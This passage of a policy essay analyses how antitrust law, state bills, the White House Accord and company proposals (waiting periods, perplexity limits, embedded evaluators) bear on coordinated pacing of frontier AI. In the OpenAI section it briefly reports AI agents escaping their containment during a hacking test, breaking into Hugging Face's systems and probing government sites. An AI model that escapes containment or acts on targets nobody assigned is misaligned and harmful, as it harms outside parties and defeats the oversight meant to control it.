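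Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred this solution. They generally opposed an antitrust exemption, and one warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. The panel's reluctance to exempt large companies is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby.

However, guidance only shows companies what the federal agencies will do. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

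#### A statutory exemption

Congress could stop those suits too by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

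The two requests are compatible, since a company that wants binding rules may also want permission to cooperate until they exist. But the suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow the race down, and asks whether the industry should police itself. If an agreement can't take effect without the leader, the leader can block it, and a broad exemption would let the leader use that power to write terms that suit it. A narrower law could protect agreements only if an independent body had approved them and the companies had not discussed prices or customers.

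Companies may be able to cooperate in some ways without a new law. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For example, Felstead notes that a statute already gives rule-of-reason treatment to organisations that develop technical standards. That could help companies agree on how to test a model, but it is less clear that it would cover a promise to stop training one.

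#### Limits set by government

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Amodei has moved towards this solution. Huamani reports that in September Amodei suggested that the government mediate discussions between the labs "or at least enable" them. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would pace frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the design of its own successors.

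A legal limit also serves the same purpose as an assurance contract, because it binds all domestic rivals at once so that none has to slow down alone. A company that sincerely wants joint restraint should therefore support one. If a company blames antitrust law for its failure to coordinate but also opposes a mandatory limit on the same terms, antitrust law probably isn't its real objection.

A national limit would not bind developers abroad, so Congress could make it conditional too, taking effect only when China adopted a matching limit and inspectors could check both. That would protect American developers from slowing down alone, but it would let China decide whether the American limit ever applied.

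## What leading developers have offered and resisted

By December 2026, the leading companies had taken positions on bills, signed an accord and slowed some of their own work. Their record can be compared with what a leader should do according to the theory.

### What the theory predicts

If leading developers compare an agreement with what they would get without one, we should expect them to prefer rules that preserve their rank, because an equal deal is usually worse for them than racing only if it means losing their lead. We should also expect them to make promises that demand little of them more readily than promises that demand a lot, and to resist giving outsiders control over their pace, since whoever holds that control could later take their lead away.

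The prediction about promises that require little of companies is a weak test, because almost any theory of how companies behave implies it. The other two predictions are stronger tests, because a company that feared catastrophe more than second place would sometimes support a rule that threatened its rank, or accept an outside body with the power to stop it.

Writers on AI safety forums often propose another test. A company that wants everyone to slow down, and keeps going only because its rivals do, should lobby for a law that slows everyone. With the payoffs used earlier, each developer in the prisoner's dilemma gets 2.5 from joint restraint and 1.0 from a joint race, so a law that binds both would leave each 1.5 better off. If lobbying raises the chance of that law by five percentage points, a developer should be willing to spend up to 0.075 on lobbying. A leader in deadlock gets 2.8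 from the race, so the law would leave it 0.3 worse off, and it should be willing to spend up to 0.015 to prevent the same increase.

Silence on a bill is weak evidence that a company is insincere, because a sincere company might dislike the bill's details or not want to pay for a campaign when its rivals would get the same law for free. Spending money to defeat a rule that binds all rivals equally is stronger evidence. Lobbying hard for a rule doesn't prove that a company is sincere, since the rule might hurt its rivals more than itself.

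### Two California bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, gave the companies an early chance to support binding rules. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and let the state's attorney general sue.

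OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then well behind the leaders, said California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

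A year before that fight, Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Such an agency would have had more control over OpenAI than SB 1047 gave California, but Congress was not close to creating one, so OpenAI gave up little by proposing it. OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules could explain both positions, since a company that operates nationwide has good reason to dislike 50 sets of state rules.

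Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

SB 53 is binding, and the state can check whether a company has published and reported what it should. But the largest fine is $1 million per violation, and the full requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The law doesn't limit how capable models can be or how fast companies develop them, and unlike SB 1047, it doesn't ban releasing a dangerous model.

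Election spending comes closer to the forum writers' test. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict state rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman's donation may not reflect OpenAI's position, and Leading the Future says it wants national rules in place of state ones. Still, both sides spent money, so this is better evidence than their essays.

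### The employees' statement

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of the frontier companies write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They want Washington to back work across countries on tools that would make it possible to slow AI development once AI itself is carrying it out. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta.

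The signers made no commitments for themselves or their employers, so there was nothing to check, and they probably gave up little by signing. They wanted the option to slow down but didn't say when anyone should use it.

The statement may still have been useful, because it let people at rival companies see how many others shared their concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. If the companies are in a stag hunt, a public list of names can make each company more confident that its rivals would also hold back. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

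### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed some of its own work that summer. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company was pausing work on its next model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited an incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking abilities, escaped the systems meant to contain them and broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

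In late September OpenAI paused again, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

OpenAI paused even though no rival did, so these pauses are better evidence of concern than a conditional promise would be. They also fit the finding that danger can make a leader slow down alone. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and when it was safe to resume, and no outside body could extend one.

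It is also hard to judge how much the September pause hurt OpenAI. Constantin reports that OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". By 11 September, about five weeks after the first slowdown, it had launched GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power can use chips freed from training to serve its customers, so a pause may hurt it less than it would hurt a rival with chips to spare.

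### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In the essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had told it to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. In the earlier model, this amounts to arguing that q, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, was higher than people had thought.

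The essay proposed three steps. In the first, the only one that bound anyone, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The second, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, needed the cooperation of the other companies and probably the government, and the third needed China's.

Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which fits the prediction that leading developers will resist agreements that threaten their rank.

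Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea in public, which required little of them while the harder steps still depended on everyone else. At a recent staff meeting, according to Siddiqui, Altman had also raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause, so his support wasn't just a response to a rival's publicity. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing the companies to go faster.

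It is unclear which company led at the time. Karpf describes Anthropic as winning, citing its profits and planned share sale, but GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's capability index until November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when two firms are level, neither can make the frontier safer by slowing down alone, but both may gain from slowing down together. That would explain why both companies called for joint limits while still releasing stronger models.

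### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

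- controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories have to pay for staff and audits, but they can develop AI as fast as before, so the accord doesn't change who is ahead. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so they are a weak check on a decision the board supports.

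Leaders and followers all signed the accord, as the theory would predict for an agreement that requires little of them and preserves their rank. Nvidia, which would lose sales under a limit on compute, could sign this one without losing any. But the signatures don't show that the companies would have refused something stricter, because the government wasn't asking for it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

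The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much the accord had achieved. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence. The delay was a bigger sacrifice than signing the accord, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead. Anthropic went ahead with its own public share sale in November, after warning investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

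### The proposals of 30 November

#### Anthropic's delay and its draft rules

In the second pacing essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The government could also block a model's release, or even its internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

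In 2024 Anthropic wanted California to have less power to act before harm occurred, but two years later its chief executive asked for government to have the power to stop training. That request is the clearest evidence against the prediction that leaders resist outside control over their pace. A waiting period could also delay the leader more than its followers, since a follower whose new model doesn't advance the frontier may not have to wait.

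The proposal should be discounted as much as Altman's call for licensing, because it requires nothing of Anthropic unless Congress acts. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's support for three bills meant to hold back China, which would help preserve the American lead. The voluntary steps Anthropic took at the same time are easier to assess.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks because it wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, says that no security incident prompted the delay.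 He calls it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure for the effect on danger. The AI Futures Project's model implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Much of Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

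Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, six weeks is about 1.6 points of progress. That could matter a great deal between two nearly tied companies, but it matters much less to when somebody builds a dangerous system. Lifland's figure also leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, which were the main purpose of the delay.

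Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects waiting periods to have a larger effect than the training delay:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
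| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain estimates. They assume that the 14-day period lasts throughout the rapid advance, and that the longer period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic can end its experiment at any time. The evaluators it has let in could see whether it is keeping its promise but couldn't force it to.

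#### OpenAI's limits without numbers

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles in full. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman write that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control.

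Constantin points out that the principles don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since companies can agree on a principle before they agree on a number. But a company can't break a limit that has no number, so endorsing the principles doesn't restrict OpenAI yet. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had promised concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon".

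OpenAI argues in an essay that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, which is also the reason for an assurance contract. Unlike such a contract, the essay doesn't state what a rival would have to do, so no rival could accept it as written.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI did propose a way to measure progress. Before a model learns to reason or follow instructions, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large amount of text. Its loss on new text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gave the right token a one-in-two chance every time would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

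Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI can do comes from this stage, and that later methods mainly harness it. Under the proposal, labs would use "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). They would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

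OpenAI published its own scores at the same time. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

#### The technical arguments

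Perplexity has the advantage of putting models of very different ability on one scale, and developers can measure it before spending months on later training. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

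But perplexity doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which makes it more capable without improving its base. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same loss of about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about 13 months of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's data, where GPT-5.2 has a pretraining score close to GPT-4's, though GPT-4 is nearly three years older.

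Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a frontier that now advances 14 points a year would still advance about seven.

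Kaplan also worries that labs facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Each lab measures loss on its own private code and breaks text into tokens in its own way, so one company's 0.76 isn't comparable with another's.

#### Whom a limit would bind

The choice of measure also affects which labs have to stop. Suppose labs A and B have equally capable models, but A relies more on pretraining and has a loss of 0.75, while B relies more on reinforcement learning and has a loss of 0.80 on the same text. A ban on losses below 0.76 would stop A immediately and let B continue, while a limit on capability at today's level would stop both. A would therefore argue for measuring capability and B for measuring perplexity, even if both wanted a limit. Krasner found the same kind of dispute in telecommunications.

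Outsiders can't tell which of these positions OpenAI and Anthropic are in, because the two companies' scores aren't comparable. Mowshowitz sees a large improvement in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. A perplexity limit near the current level would therefore constrain that next model, which is some evidence that OpenAI is sincere. But Pachocki hasn't said where the limit should be, and OpenAI could ask for one that its next model would meet.

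Anthropic also has interests in the dispute. Kaplan's alternative includes evaluators inside labs, which Anthropic already has, and Anthropic has preferred to judge models by testing what they can do. But Kaplan's main technical objection is sound whatever the motive, since Mowshowitz and Ivanov reach similar conclusions and have no frontier model to protect.

Both companies also gave up some secrecy. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan responded 12 days later by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. A company that only wanted to appear cooperative could have kept these figures secret, as both had until then. To show whom a limit would bind, the companies would have to let an outside evaluator score all their models on the same hidden text and convert the results into a unit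 that doesn't depend on tokens, such as bits per character.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has begun using outside evaluators, the only part of the pacing plan it has started. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. The September essay uses METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as its example.

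Karpf doubts that the evaluators can be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators as much as the company's own staff, the evaluators have a reason to please the company. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

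Karpf's objection is stronger against voluntary arrangements than against Amodei's full proposal, which would legally require evaluators at every frontier company. Much would then depend on who chose and paid the evaluators. A regulator could collect a fee from all the companies, assign the evaluators itself, and bar them from working for a company for some years after inspecting it. Only the regulator should be able to remove them. Anthropic could show its sincerity by accepting such terms before a law requires them.

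### Do leaders want rules that hurt their rivals?

Critics often accuse leading AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to control it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows why a leader might welcome regulation. A measure that raises a company's own costs can still increase its profits if its rivals' costs rise enough. Suppose a rule costs the leader $2 per customer and its rivals $6, and the market price rises by $3. The leader earns $1 more on every customer it keeps, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss to drive its rivals out, as it would in a price war.

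A coal company made an accusation of this kind in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1965. The company alleged that large, mechanised producers had agreed with the miners' union on wages too high for small mines to afford, because small mines needed more workers per ton.

Safety rules can similarly burden smaller companies more when compliance costs the same regardless of a company's size. If audits, security and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10 percent at one with $500 million. A ceiling on capability, by contrast, stops the most advanced company first. The charge of raising rivals' costs is therefore most plausible for testing and auditing rules, and least plausible for a ceiling that the leader has nearly reached.

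The critics make the charge for different reasons. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the September plan benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise the plan if it became an obstacle. He would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz warned in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that big companies use regulation to keep start-ups out. Their firm invests in start-ups and helped fund Leading the Future, so they have as clear an interest in weak rules as Anthropic may have in strict ones.

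In *The real AI fight* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow argued that people who fear superintelligence and people who want to hurry towards it both exaggerate what AI can do, and that their quarrel distracts from the harm it already causes. On this view, a company's warnings also advertise its products. The charge of exaggeration is much weaker now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but even accurate warnings can be good advertising.

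Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in 2023 that rules for superintelligence shouldn't apply to much weaker technology, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports. SB 53 similarly exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so, but says it hasn't always.

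Amodei's position on liability is harder to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage. Amodei opposes any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits if it complies with AI legislation, and wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws. A leader with many customers would probably gain most from protection against lawsuits. The waiting period, which Amodei proposed after Karpf made the charge, also fits that charge poorly, because it would bind Anthropic whenever Anthropic advanced the frontier.

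#### Evidence that could separate the motives

A leader that wants an advantage and a leader that fears catastrophe can support many of the same rules. They should behave differently in these situations:

| Situation | A company seeking an advantage | A company mainly concerned about safety |
|---|---|---|
| It loses or gains the lead | Changes which limits it supports | Keeps supporting the same limits |
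| Negotiators choose the first limit | Wants one above its own next model | Accepts one that stops its next model |
| Legislators exempt small, low-risk developers | Opposes the exemption | Accepts it |
| A bill contains the terms it proposed | Lobbies to weaken them | Spends money to defend them |

The first test may soon be possible because the lead changes so often. If OpenAI supports perplexity limits only while another measure would hurt it more, or Anthropic loses interest in waiting periods when it has the best model, the pattern should be visible within a year or two. A single change of stance would prove little, since the company might have learned something new about the danger.

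Google, Meta and xAI have published less detailed pacing proposals than Anthropic and OpenAI, but they should face the same tests. A company that says little can attract less criticism than one that makes an imperfect offer, because critics have fewer promises to examine.

Internal documents would be better evidence than any public position. A company's forecasts might show that it expected a rule to remove competitors, or that it expected to lose money and supported the rule anyway. The subscribers' antitrust suit could reveal some of these documents if it reaches the exchange of evidence.
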